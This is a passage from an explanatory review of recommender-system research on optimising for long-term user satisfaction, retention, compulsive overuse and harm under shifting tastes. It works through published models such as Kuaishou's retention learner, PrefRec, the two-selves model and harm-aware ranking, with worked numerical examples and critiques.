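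In offline tests, Li and colleagues compared this system with others that use survey data, including one that, like Google's, has an extra output for predicted satisfaction. In one of the app's two settings, the new system put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the Google-style model. In a seven-day live test, it raised the satisfied measure by 0.93% in one setting and 0.53% in the other, and cut the dissatisfied measure by 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent, so satisfaction and engagement did not conflict here.

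### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta's survey asks users how likely they are to come back to the platform for similar posts. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether they helped predict who would return the next day. A model that already had 28 days of each user's history was right 78% of the time, and adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, gave no significant improvement.

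A question about returning unsurprisingly predicts returning. The question may also measure something other than approval, since people can expect to come back to a feed they would rather give up.

To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict p, the chance that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They then adjusted each video's ordinary score as follows:

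- above p = 0.76, add a fixed bonus
- below p = 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − p
- in between, change nothing

The middle range keeps uncertain predictions from changing the order. In a 14-day live test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by only 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish a longer-run benefit to users.

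Another Meta system is trained on answers to the interest question, even though those answers had barely helped to predict returns. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match for someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In live tests on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. These results are compatible with the prediction test, because one answer may reveal little about whether that person will return tomorrow, while many answers together can still help a ranker choose better videos.

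### Return visits as a delayed reward

A platform can also use return visits as the reward, which avoids survey non-response but makes it hard to credit individual videos. If someone watches 60 videos tonight and comes back tomorrow, the log doesn't show which ones helped bring them back.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) treats absence as a penalty. Whenever a Kuaishou user requests more videos, the system's action in the MDP is to choose eight weights between 0 and 4 for the usual scoring formula. The user then gets the six videos with the highest scores.

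The cost is zero at every request except the last in a session, when it is the time T until the user next opens the app. The system minimises

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. The discount applies only between sessions. If it applied at every request, the first choice in a session of 50 requests would get only about 8% of the credit or blame for the next return.

Raw return times mostly reflect people's habits, so Cai and colleagues divide each one by the user's predicted return time. This prediction is (1 − p) × T₆₀, where T₆₀ is the time within which 60% of returns happen and p is the user's predicted chance of returning by then. Suppose T₆₀ is ten hours. A regular user with p = 0.8 has a predicted time of two hours, so a three-hour absence scores 1.5. An occasional user with p = 0.2 has a predicted time of eight hours, so the same absence gets a better score, 0.375.

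Scores are capped at 3 to limit the influence of extreme cases. For the regular user in the example, a month's absence is therefore penalized no more than a six-hour one. The system is much better suited to bringing people back a little sooner than to detecting that someone has tired of it.

The deployed system also pursues immediate engagement. A second critic predicts watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and the policy weights the two critics equally. Cai and colleagues compared the system with an automated search for good ranking weights in a live test of more than 100 days. App openings ended 0.45% higher, daily users 0.2% higher and next-day retention 0.053% higher. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a one-week test would have missed most of the effect. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise.

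### Predicting returns from early signals

Waiting months for every result is impractical, so platforms look for early signals that predict later visits. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) supports using such signals at Google because return visits are sparse and any single recommendation is only weakly connected to them.

Suppose 60% of people who save a post return within a week, against 40% of everyone else. If 10% of people save something, 42% of people return (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40%). A new ranker that raises the share of savers to 12% should raise the return rate to 42.4%, and the platform can make this estimate on the first day. The estimate assumes that the extra savers behave like the existing ones. If they saved something only because the save button got bigger, they might still return at the 40% rate, which would leave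 the overall rate at 42%.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) links each save on Pinterest to later visits to the saved item, since returning for something unrelated is no evidence that the save mattered. Using predictions of these visits to rank related pins raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

### PrefRec and its scripted teacher

PrefRec learns the reward itself. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, argue that it is hard to say how much one video contributed to someone's loyalty but easy to compare two long histories. If one user visits more and more often and another drifts away, the first history is better. A "teacher" labels many such pairs, and a neural network learns a reward r for each step that explains the labels:

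P(history 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₀ + e^R₁)

R₀ and R₁ are the sums of r over the two histories. If the totals are 3 and 2, the history with the higher total has a 73% chance of being preferred. With enough pairs, the network can learn which steps tend to occur in preferred histories, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise r. Chatbot developers use the same approach to learn from people's comparisons of answers.

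A script, not people, labelled the 20,000 pairs in PrefRec's experiment, although the paper's full title mentions "human preferences". The script compared the two members of each pair by how far each session exceeded the user's average length, how much sooner than average the user came back, or both. Xue and colleagues regard rising use as a sign that the user is satisfied.

On logs from about 100,000 users of a short-video app, PrefRec scored 21% above the best alternative for session length and 55% above it for visit frequency. The test applied importance weighting to old logs and scored PrefRec on the same measures of length and frequency that the script had used to compare user histories. The result therefore shows that the network could recover the script's criteria, but not that anyone would prefer the resulting feed. Real people could replace the script, but they would need to judge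 histories of 100 requests each and might not agree that more use is better.

### Simulated users

Pinterest's *RecoMind* tries out recommendations on simulated users, so that its mistakes don't annoy real ones. The simulator is the company's existing ranking model. Given a user, a video and the user's recent history, the model predicts the chance of a save, a watch of at least ten seconds, a hide or an exit. The simulator adds the likely responses to the history, and *RecoMind* makes another recommendation. This repeats until the simulator predicts that the user will leave.

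Pinterest's learner starts as a copy of the ranking model and explores mainly among the 25% of videos to which it already assigns the highest values. Its reward is the predicted chance of a save, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, so a save ten videos later counts about 6% as much as one now. The paper's title refers to "user satisfaction", but its measures are views, saves and session length. Pinterest tested the learner in 100,000 simulated sessions and then on 40 million people.

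| Measure | Simulated change | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Watched for at least ten seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Saves | +4.8% | +3.69% |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of all three changes, but not their size. The gains are large partly because the baseline ranked items only by the immediate chance of a save, rather than by a full scoring formula. Hides also fell by 2.5% in the simulation, but the published live results don't include them.

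A simulator made from a ranking model has the same limitations as that model. It can represent someone who tires of a topic within the recent history it takes as input, but not someone who feels worse about the app after a month, because its training data contains no record of that.

The method in Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, has so far been tested only on simulated users. A large language model chooses which categories to show next, and a reinforcement learner picks videos within them. After each session, the language model writes advice for later sessions. "Long-term user satisfaction" here means the total number of clicks in a session of at most 20 rounds.

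On one of the two datasets, this total was 12.3, compared with 9.8 for the best alternative. Clicks per round were nearly the same (0.719 and 0.720), so the whole gain came from longer sessions. On the other dataset, the method again had the highest total, although four of the eight alternatives did better per round.

The simulator's rule for leaving explains much of this. The simulated user's remaining patience drops by one round whenever consecutive lists contain items from the same category. Xia and colleagues instruct the language model to avoid overexposed categories, so their method does what the rule rewards. The experiment shows that a language model can plan for variety, but it can't test whether variety keeps people satisfied, because that assumption is built into the simulator. The assumption would be wrong for someone who opens the app to watch ten cooking videos in a row.

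### When the measures disagree

Suppose a woman opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap. She finds a clear explanation in two minutes, gives it the top rating in a survey and doesn't need the app again for a week. On another evening she scrolls for an hour, rates a video as a waste of time and opens the app again at breakfast. A reward based on survey answers would be higher for the first evening, but a recommender trained on session length or how soon she returns would learn to produce more evenings like the second.

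Return visits and session length can conflict too. Among the algorithms that Xue and colleagues compared with PrefRec, the best for session length was third best for visit frequency. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites research showing that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The retention system at Kuaishou can't distinguish these from enjoyment, because they all shorten the time between visits.

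Survey answers are closer to what people think, but the questions at Google, Kuaishou and Meta each concern a single item. Someone can be content with each of 60 videos and still regret spending an hour watching them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) regards the preferences people state through controls and settings as the most robust evidence, where available. However, only a fraction of users use those controls, and like survey respondents, they are not a random sample.

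## Users who quit or overuse: when engagement and welfare part

When a feed fails its users, some leave and others stay longer than they want to, so failure can appear in the logs as either low or high use. Continued use usually counts as a sign of satisfaction in models of users who leave, but not in models of overuse.

### Users who leave when dissatisfied

In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) give each piece of content two values, the revenue it earns and the experience it gives the user. The user's satisfaction, x, is the running total of past experiences. After each view, the user continues with probability f(x), where the "demand function" f never falls as satisfaction rises. A user who has left returns at each later step with probability (1 − c) · f(x), where c measures friction on a scale from 0 to 1. At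 c = 0, a user who has left is as likely to return as an equally satisfied current user is to continue, and at c = 1 users who leave never return.

This is an MDP whose state is the user's satisfaction and whether the user is present. While the user is away, the platform can do nothing and earns nothing. Calvano and colleagues simplify the problem by counting views instead of time steps. An absence only delays the next view, and delay reduces the value of future revenue. The problem is therefore equivalent to one in which the user never leaves but the discount factor depends on satisfaction. It is γ · f̃(x) instead of γ, where

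f̃ = f + (1 − f) · γr / (1 − γ + γr), with r = (1 − c) · f

The first term covers users who continue at once, and the second covers those who return later. A bad choice here reduces the weight on everything that follows, whereas in the Fresh/Tired example it made the next post less rewarding.

The main result on optimal selection applies when each extra unit of experience reduces revenue by one unit and f rises in steps. Under the best policy, satisfaction moves in only one direction, and either settles exactly at the edge of a step or falls forever while the platform shows whatever earns most. The platform therefore never makes users happier than its target threshold. With k steps, an algorithm finds the best policy in time proportional to k².

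### When sensitive users get better content

Demand elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. "Modified demand elasticity" is the slope of log f̃(x), roughly the percentage by which one more unit of satisfaction raises the discounted chance of another view.

In an example adapted from Calvano and colleagues, a user continues with probability 60% when satisfaction is between 0 and 4, continues with probability 99% when it is 4 or more, and leaves for good when it falls below 0. The user starts at 0, and γ is 0.9. Ordinary content earns 1 and leaves satisfaction unchanged. A treat, such as an ad-free film that the platform has to license, raises satisfaction by 4 but earns 4 less than ordinary content, a loss of 3. A hard sell lowers satisfaction by 4 and earns 4 more than ordinary content. Holding a user at a constant level with ordinary content is worth 1/(1 − γf̃).

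| Strategy | Revenue, no friction | Revenue, complete friction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content throughout | 6.40 | 2.17 |
| One treat, then ordinary content | 5.91 | 5.17 |
| One hard sell, after which the user leaves | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The platform does best to leave the user at 60% when there is no friction, and to offer the treat when friction is complete. Friction costs the platform money but gets the user better content. Moving from 60% to 99% raises f̃ by only 7% without friction, because a user who leaves will soon be back, but by 65% with complete friction.

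But greater sensitivity doesn't always help. If the two probabilities were 10% and 30%, moving the user up would be worth 1.8 without friction and only 0.27 with complete friction. Friction still makes demand more elastic, but such a user will probably leave soon anyway, so there is little future revenue to protect. In a smooth version of the model, Calvano and colleagues find that a little more friction improves the content only if (2 − cγ) · f exceeds 1. That requires a probability of continuing above 50% when starting from no friction, and above about 91% near complete friction with γ = 0.9.

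They also prove that if a user brings in enough revenue, it is unprofitable for the platform to leave that user below a given level of satisfaction for a substantial share of views. The revenue required is inversely proportional to the modified elasticity at that level, so doubling the elasticity halves the required revenue. This is a sufficient condition with unspecified constants, and the platform may still neglect a sensitive user who brings in little revenue.

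The platform shows very satisfied and very dissatisfied users the highest-earning content next, because one more view barely changes whether they continue. In the basic model, satisfaction doesn't fade over time, so the platform can give up some of a loyal user's accumulated satisfaction to earn more.

Measuring satisfaction by continued use assumes that people keep using an app because it benefits them. Under that assumption, someone who cannot stop scrolling would count as highly satisfied.

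### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and assumes that the platform wants only to make users happy but can see only how long they stay.

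After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account what the impulsive self will do. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Three other numbers describe the reflective self:

- v, the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested
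- q, the probability after each item that it is still interested
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing

The session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session continues for as long as the impulsive self keeps wanting another item, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. So

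session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Moreishness, p | Continued interest, q | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

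A ten-item session can therefore give the user welfare of 10 or 0, and the platform can't determine which from the length alone. If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would grow from five items to ten, and then the user would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this may explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

### When engagement is still a good guide

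Moreishness isn't always bad, since what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, welfare climbs from 5 to its peak of 6.5, and sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. Beyond that point, welfare falls while sessions keep lengthening, to a maximum of 14.5 items, where welfare is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the best for users, there are only two possible reasons. It may create a stronger urge to keep going than the best content does, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what a short one could have.

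If neither can happen much, engagement is a good guide to welfare. For example, if p never exceeds 5%, the average value of an item is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best available session averages five items, the bound implies that maximising session length lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.6, out of around 5.

To find out which kind of content it has, a platform could survey users, check whether fewer people visit as sessions lengthen, or insert breaks. In the model, a break is an item with no value and no pull. When p = 0.8, replacing one item in ten with a break raises welfare from 1 to 1.9 and shortens sessions from 9 items to 8.1. When p = 0, the same change lowers welfare from 5 to 4.4. A sharp drop in use after breaks would therefore suggest that the content is moreish.

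Users might also try to train the feed themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose reflective self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose someone would spend 30 minutes on a tempting video but only 10 on one they value more. An algorithm that maximises engagement will favour the valued kind only if they open fewer than a third of the tempting videos it offers. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only sufficiently far-sighted users find it worthwhile. Shirali shows that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can greatly reduce the foresight needed.

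### Simulated addiction

In the two-selves model, people overuse an app despite knowing better. People might also overuse an app because they haven't learned how it affects them. Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated users who learn by reinforcement in a small world with states for being healthy, neutral, using the recommender and suffering the aftereffects. Long use risks significant aftereffects. The recommender is a bandit that learns which content users accept and gives more weight to recent responses.

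Each user combines two ways of valuing an action:

Q = β · Q(model-based) + (1 − β) · Q(model-free)

The model-based part plans ahead using an internal model of the world. The model-free part repeats actions that were rewarded before, a common way to represent habit. In 900 runs for each setting, users with a higher β were more likely to find the optimal policy. More planning at each step helped users find it sooner. When Bolis and colleagues hid the healthy state from users, many more became "addicted".

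However, they define an addicted user as one who doesn't follow the optimal policy, so slow learners and people who use the app too little would also count as addicted. Planning with an accurate model is a way to find the optimal policy, so it reduces addiction almost by definition. Hiding the healthy state works similarly, since users can't plan for an outcome they think is impossible. Oddly, addiction also rose among purely habitual users, who have no internal model to distort, so the change seems to have affected more than beliefs. The simulation illustrates how ignorance could lead to overuse, but it used no human data and can't show how often this happens.

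### Tests on behavioural data

Interrupting people seems to help in the laboratory. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, tested an app that periodically interrupted short videos with a live camera image of the viewer, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. Among 84 participants, cues that drew viewers' attention to themselves disrupted mindless viewing and let them stop voluntarily. This fits the idea that a pause returns control to the reflective self, though a laboratory session can't show whether the effect lasts.

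*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform. Between one and five in the morning, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, overall use rose by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and their responses to the reminders led it to show more. The reminders were therefore not breaks in Kleinberg's sense, because they themselves attracted users. The experiment also shows a gap in the two-selves model, which assumes that the mix of content stays fixed while the user reacts. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match to users' underlying preferences, but they infer those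 preferences from behaviour. Showing more celebrity videos late at night could equally have made the feed harder to stop watching.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted an addiction model to two public datasets, one of them from Kuaishou. Economists' models of addiction add something that the two-selves model lacks, which is that past consumption changes how rewarding the next dose is. The fitted equation is

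utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of time spent on the current video and T is a decaying total of earlier viewing in the session. A positive w means that having watched more makes further watching more rewarding. It was positive in both datasets, and the estimated peak came after 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 in the other.

But "utility" here is the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video watched. A positive w therefore shows that engagement leads to more engagement, which would also be true of someone absorbed in a good series. Xu and colleagues then used the equation to train a language model to imitate users. Showing these simulated users more varied videos moved the peak from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and made w negative. The researchers recommend varied feeds to protect teenagers, and add that the simulator could also help platforms keep adults watching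 without burning them out.

*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) offers a more direct test by comparing TikTok users' behaviour with their survey answers. In one version of the analysis, the 31 users whose answers suggested the highest likelihood of addiction watched 1.8 times as much as the 39 with the lowest, and returned to the app in less than half the time. But their sessions weren't longer, at about 29 videos against 31. Session length, the signal in the two-selves model, would not have identified these users. The model also assumes that only the reflective self decides to open the app, so it can't represent someone who opens it compulsively.

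### Which self to serve

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. One can object that this builds a value judgement into the welfare formula, which gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure. Someone who regrets an evening of celebrity gossip may be reporting what they think they ought to enjoy. Better data wouldn't settle this. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) found that a mixture of two decision systems fitted an older set of choices over time better than several standard models did. That is evidence that people sometimes choose as if they had two systems, but it doesn't show which one a feed should serve.

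Treating every click as a considered choice is also an assumption. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that choices alone don't reveal preferences, and that introspection and discussion are needed too. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. This definition doesn't require two selves. It also means a click can mislead because the user lacked information or good options, not only because they lacked self-control.

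Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, argue that favouring the reflective self is not paternalistic, because any recommender has to choose which self to serve. They suggest letting users choose between an engagement-based feed and the system they propose, and expect users always to pick the proposed system because it serves the self that is choosing. This is a fair argument for offering the choice, but it doesn't show that the self who picks a feed has more authority than the self who later uses it.

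Their system gives each item an enrichment value and a temptation value. Users choose by a weighted average of the two, and the system recommends whatever leads to the most enrichment, including from activities outside the app. Suppose temptation gets three-quarters of the weight. A lecture with enrichment of 8 and temptation of 0 scores 2, and a popular science show with enrichment of 6 and temptation of 8 scores 7.5. If the alternative is online gambling, with a score of 5, the system should recommend the show, because a user offered the lecture would go and gamble. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with enrichment of 9 and a score of 3, it should recommend the lecture, so that the student goes back to studying.

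In a test on film ratings from the website MovieLens, the system produced more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings or clicks. But Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment, not temptation. A real platform would also have to find out what its users would otherwise be doing and be willing to send some of them away.

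## Harm when recommendations change what users want

Even if a platform keeps every harmful item out of its feed, its recommendations can still affect how much harmful material users see, because they can change what users look for elsewhere. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues studied this situation in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), testing their ideas in simulation rather than on a live feed.

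In their model, the recommender shows a few harmless items at each step. The user either clicks on one or ignores them all and picks something from everything that exists, on or off the platform, including harmful items. Each item has a score that measures its appeal to this user. If S is the total score of the items shown,

Pr(click) = S / (S + c)

Pr(harm) = (1 − Pr(click)) · h

Here c sets how readily the user ignores recommendations. The harmful share, h, is the total score of all harmful items divided by the total score of all items, so it is the chance that a user who ignores the feed picks something harmful. The recommender maximises

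f = Pr(click) − w · Pr(harm)

where w is the weight on harm.

### Why the penalty does nothing when tastes are fixed

Substituting the formula for harm into the objective gives

f = (1 + w·h) · Pr(click) − w·h

If the user's tastes never change, h is a constant, and the recommender can influence only the click probability. Multiplying that probability by a positive number and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy scores highest. Raising w therefore lowers the objective without changing the best policy, which is to show the items the user is most likely to click.

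This is because the recommender can keep people from harmful material only by offering them something they would rather click. The result depends on the platform having already removed everything harmful from its own content. In the Fresh/Tired example, the feed's own posts caused the harm, so the weight mattered.

### Tastes that follow consumption

Chee and colleagues then let tastes change. A list of numbers u describes the user, a list v describes each item, and the item's score is e^(v·u), where v·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After each choice,

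next taste = β · (starting taste) + α · (item consumed) + (1 − α − β) · (current taste)

This is called an attraction model because tastes move towards whatever the user consumes, at a rate α that can differ between harmful and harmless items. The β term pulls tastes back towards their starting point. Chee and colleagues average over the items the user might choose, so tastes follow a deterministic path.

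If the policy stays the same, tastes may settle where these pulls balance. Writing u₀ for the starting taste and pᵥ for the chance that the user consumes item v, this stationary profile is

ū = (β·u₀ + Σ αᵥ·pᵥ·v) / (β + Σ αᵥ·pᵥ)

It is a weighted average of the starting taste and everything the user consumes. The formula doesn't give ū directly, because the probabilities on the right-hand side also depend on ū. But one can guess a taste, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat.

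Chee and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches a single answer if the numbers describing the items are small enough. The condition is very strict. With the settings of their film experiment, it would require a user's initial scores for all 100 films to lie within about 0.1% of one another. Rescaling the data, as they suggest, doesn't solve this, because shrinking the items' numbers means enlarging the user's. However, the procedure can converge without meeting the condition, and it converged in all their tests.

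### Stunts and cookery

Suppose a user's taste is a single number that starts at 0.1. The platform can show a stunt video (v = 1) or a cooking video (v = −1). A video of a dangerous dare (v = 2) is available elsewhere. Let c be 0.25 and let α equal β, so that the user's taste settles halfway between its starting value and the average of what the user consumes.

| Video shown | Clicks, fixed tastes | Harm, fixed tastes | Settled taste | Clicks, settled | Harm, settled |
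|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt | 0.816 | 0.070 | 0.57 | 0.876 | 0.071 |
| Cookery | 0.784 | 0.082 | −0.37 | 0.853 | 0.027 |

With fixed tastes, showing the stunt gets more clicks and does less harm, as the theorem implies. When tastes change in response to recommendations and then settle, a user who has been shown stunts ignores the feed less often, but the harmful share of what they pick for themselves rises from 38% to 57%. These effects cancel, so total harm stays about the same. For a user who has been shown cookery, the harmful share falls to 18%. Cookery therefore gets slightly fewer clicks than stunts but does less than half the harm, so the better choice now depends on the weight w, switching from stunts to cookery when w rises above about 0.53.

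A system can search for the best policy by picking the best one for the user's current tastes, working out where tastes would settle under it, and repeating with those tastes until the policy stops changing. The weight on harm has no effect in this search, because each choice of policy treats tastes as fixed. In the example, tastes start at 0.1 and the system picks stunts. Tastes then settle at 0.57, where stunts beat cookery by even more, so the system picks stunts again and stops.

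If w is 100, the cookery feed scores 4.4 higher on the objective than the feed that alternation finds, and if w is 1,000 it scores 44 higher. Chee and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, using a similar example in which two harmless items start out almost equally appealing, but one resembles the harmful item and the other is the harmful item's opposite. The loss can grow without limit only because w can, since the probability of harm can't differ between two feeds by more than 1.

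### Accounting for both at once

The alternative is a gradient method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the policy in whatever direction raises the objective. The effect of a small change has two parts:

total effect = effect with tastes held fixed + (shift in settled taste) · (effect of taste on the objective)

Alternation ignores the second part. Calculating it is difficult because no explicit formula gives the settled taste, but a standard result, the implicit function theorem, gives its slope anyway. If F is the right-hand side of the stationary equation and taste is a single number,

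shift in ū = (shift in F with taste held fixed) / (1 − F′)

where F′ is how fast F changes with taste. The division accounts for feedback, since a new recommendation shifts the user's taste, the new taste changes what the user consumes, and that shifts the taste again.

Suppose the feed shows stunts half the time and cookery half the time, and w is 1. Showing cookery one percentage point more often lowers the objective by 0.0007 if tastes stay the same, but the resulting change in tastes raises it by 0.0011. The gradient method therefore keeps increasing the share of cookery until the feed shows nothing else.

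The method can also get stuck. If the feed starts by showing only stunts, both parts of the effect are negative at any weight, so the method keeps that policy. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method will find the best policy. In their experiment, they ran it from nine starting points for each user and kept the best result.

### The film experiment

The experiment used ratings from the website MovieLens, covering 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on the film database IMDb rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The recommender showed one film at a time and could choose only harmless ones. The table gives the probabilities of a click and of harm once tastes had settled, with w set to 100.

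| Genre | Clicks, gradient | Harm, gradient | Clicks, alternation | Harm, alternation | Clicks, random | Harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.774 | 0.070 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
| Science fiction | 0.812 | 0.037 | 0.742 | 0.055 | 0.385 | 0.129 |
| Comedy | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.684 | 0.054 | 0.306 | 0.116 |
| Adventure | 0.676 | 0.041 | 0.666 | 0.045 | 0.303 | 0.095 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 | 0.034 | 0.662 | 0.034 | 0.223 | 0.082 |

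The gradient method did best on both measures in four genres. The paper reports this for all five, but for fantasy films alternation got more clicks with the same harm. For action films, alternation was no better than optimising for the user's starting tastes, which gave 0.778 and 0.071.

A weight of 100 on harm didn't reduce clicks because, in this model, users who click a recommendation aren't looking for something harmful at that moment. Dividing harm by the chance that the user ignores the feed gives a rough estimate of how much of what users then look for is harmful. For action films, this share is 29% under the gradient method, 31% under alternation and 32% under random choice. So the gradient method moved tastes away from harmful films only a little, and most of the reduction in harm came from people accepting more recommendations.

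The penalty apparently contributed little, since clicks and harm hardly changed when Chee and colleagues increased w from zero. The gains came from predicting how users' tastes would change, which let the system choose films they would come to like.

### When less harm costs clicks

In the stunts example, getting clicks conflicts with avoiding harm because the most clickable harmless video resembles the harmful one. The two goals also conflict when the feed contains harmful material. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg observed that engagement rises as content gets closer to breaking a platform's rules, even when users later report disliking it.

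*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on an unnamed Indian platform similar to TikTok. The experiment replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts for two million users and compared them with six million others. Over a month, random posts reduced views of "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority, by 27%, but also cut time on the platform by 35%.

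In the film experiment, random choice led to the most harm because bad recommendations sent users looking elsewhere. In India, random choice reduced harm on the platform because the normal ranking had been showing toxic posts to people who engaged with them. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw slightly more.

Kalra's results also support the idea that users look elsewhere. In a survey, the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps, so their viewing of toxic content probably fell less overall than it did on the platform.

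### Consequential rankings

Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms*, also plan for later effects, but their state describes the posts instead of the user. It includes, for example, how often people have shared each post. Each action is a complete ranking of the posts. Posts near the top collect more shares, so today's ranking affects which posts are popular tomorrow.

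The method starts from a platform's existing ranking, p₀, without needing to know what that ranking optimises. It looks for a new ranking, p, that minimises

(expected long-run cost) + λ · D(p‖p₀)

The cost might be the amount of misinformation at the top of the list over time. D is the KL divergence, which Kuaishou also used to keep one policy close to others. The existing ranking must be probabilistic, meaning that it sometimes orders the same posts differently. The solution is then

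p*(ranking) ∝ p₀(ranking) · e^(−V/λ)

where V is the long-run cost that follows from choosing that ranking, including the cost of any later departures from p₀.

As in Kuaishou's formula, a larger λ keeps the result closer to the starting point. A ranking the old system would never have shown still has zero probability, however good it is.

Calculating the exact solution is impractical for large problems, so Tabibian and colleagues also trained an approximate model by gradient descent. They compared it with a greedy rule that lowers every risky post by a fixed amount. In a simulation with four posts at a time, risky posts had a 60% chance of being misinformation and the others 10%. When both methods matched the original order equally closely, the trained model put less misinformation at the top than the greedy rule did.

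The exact solution did even better, but that result is less reliable. The published algorithm simulates many histories under the old ranking and favours those with low cost. Some histories have a low cost only because few risky posts happened to arrive, which the ranking does not control.

A second test used 68,016 comments from Reddit's Politics forum. The existing ranking put the newest comments first, and harm was measured by the incivility or unreliability of the top comment. The trained model again achieved a better trade-off than the greedy rule. An earlier version of the work, *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), reported reducing both incivility and unreliability by up to 30% with little change to the original order.

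But the comments came from an old log, so a different ranking couldn't change what people wrote next. Any advantage over the greedy rule therefore came from better-tuned weights, and the test doesn't show that planning ahead helped. Tabibian and colleagues argue that the real benefit would be larger, because people who see uncivil comments are more likely to write them.

The measure of incivility was also crude. It scored negative wording, so a comment blaming the "evil KOCH BROTHERS" got the maximum of 1.0, while one telling somebody to shut up and die got 0.4. The measure of unreliability depended on the websites a comment linked to, so a false claim without a link scored zero. A ranking trained on these scores would learn to demote negative comments but not most unsupported claims.

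### Do tastes really follow the feed?

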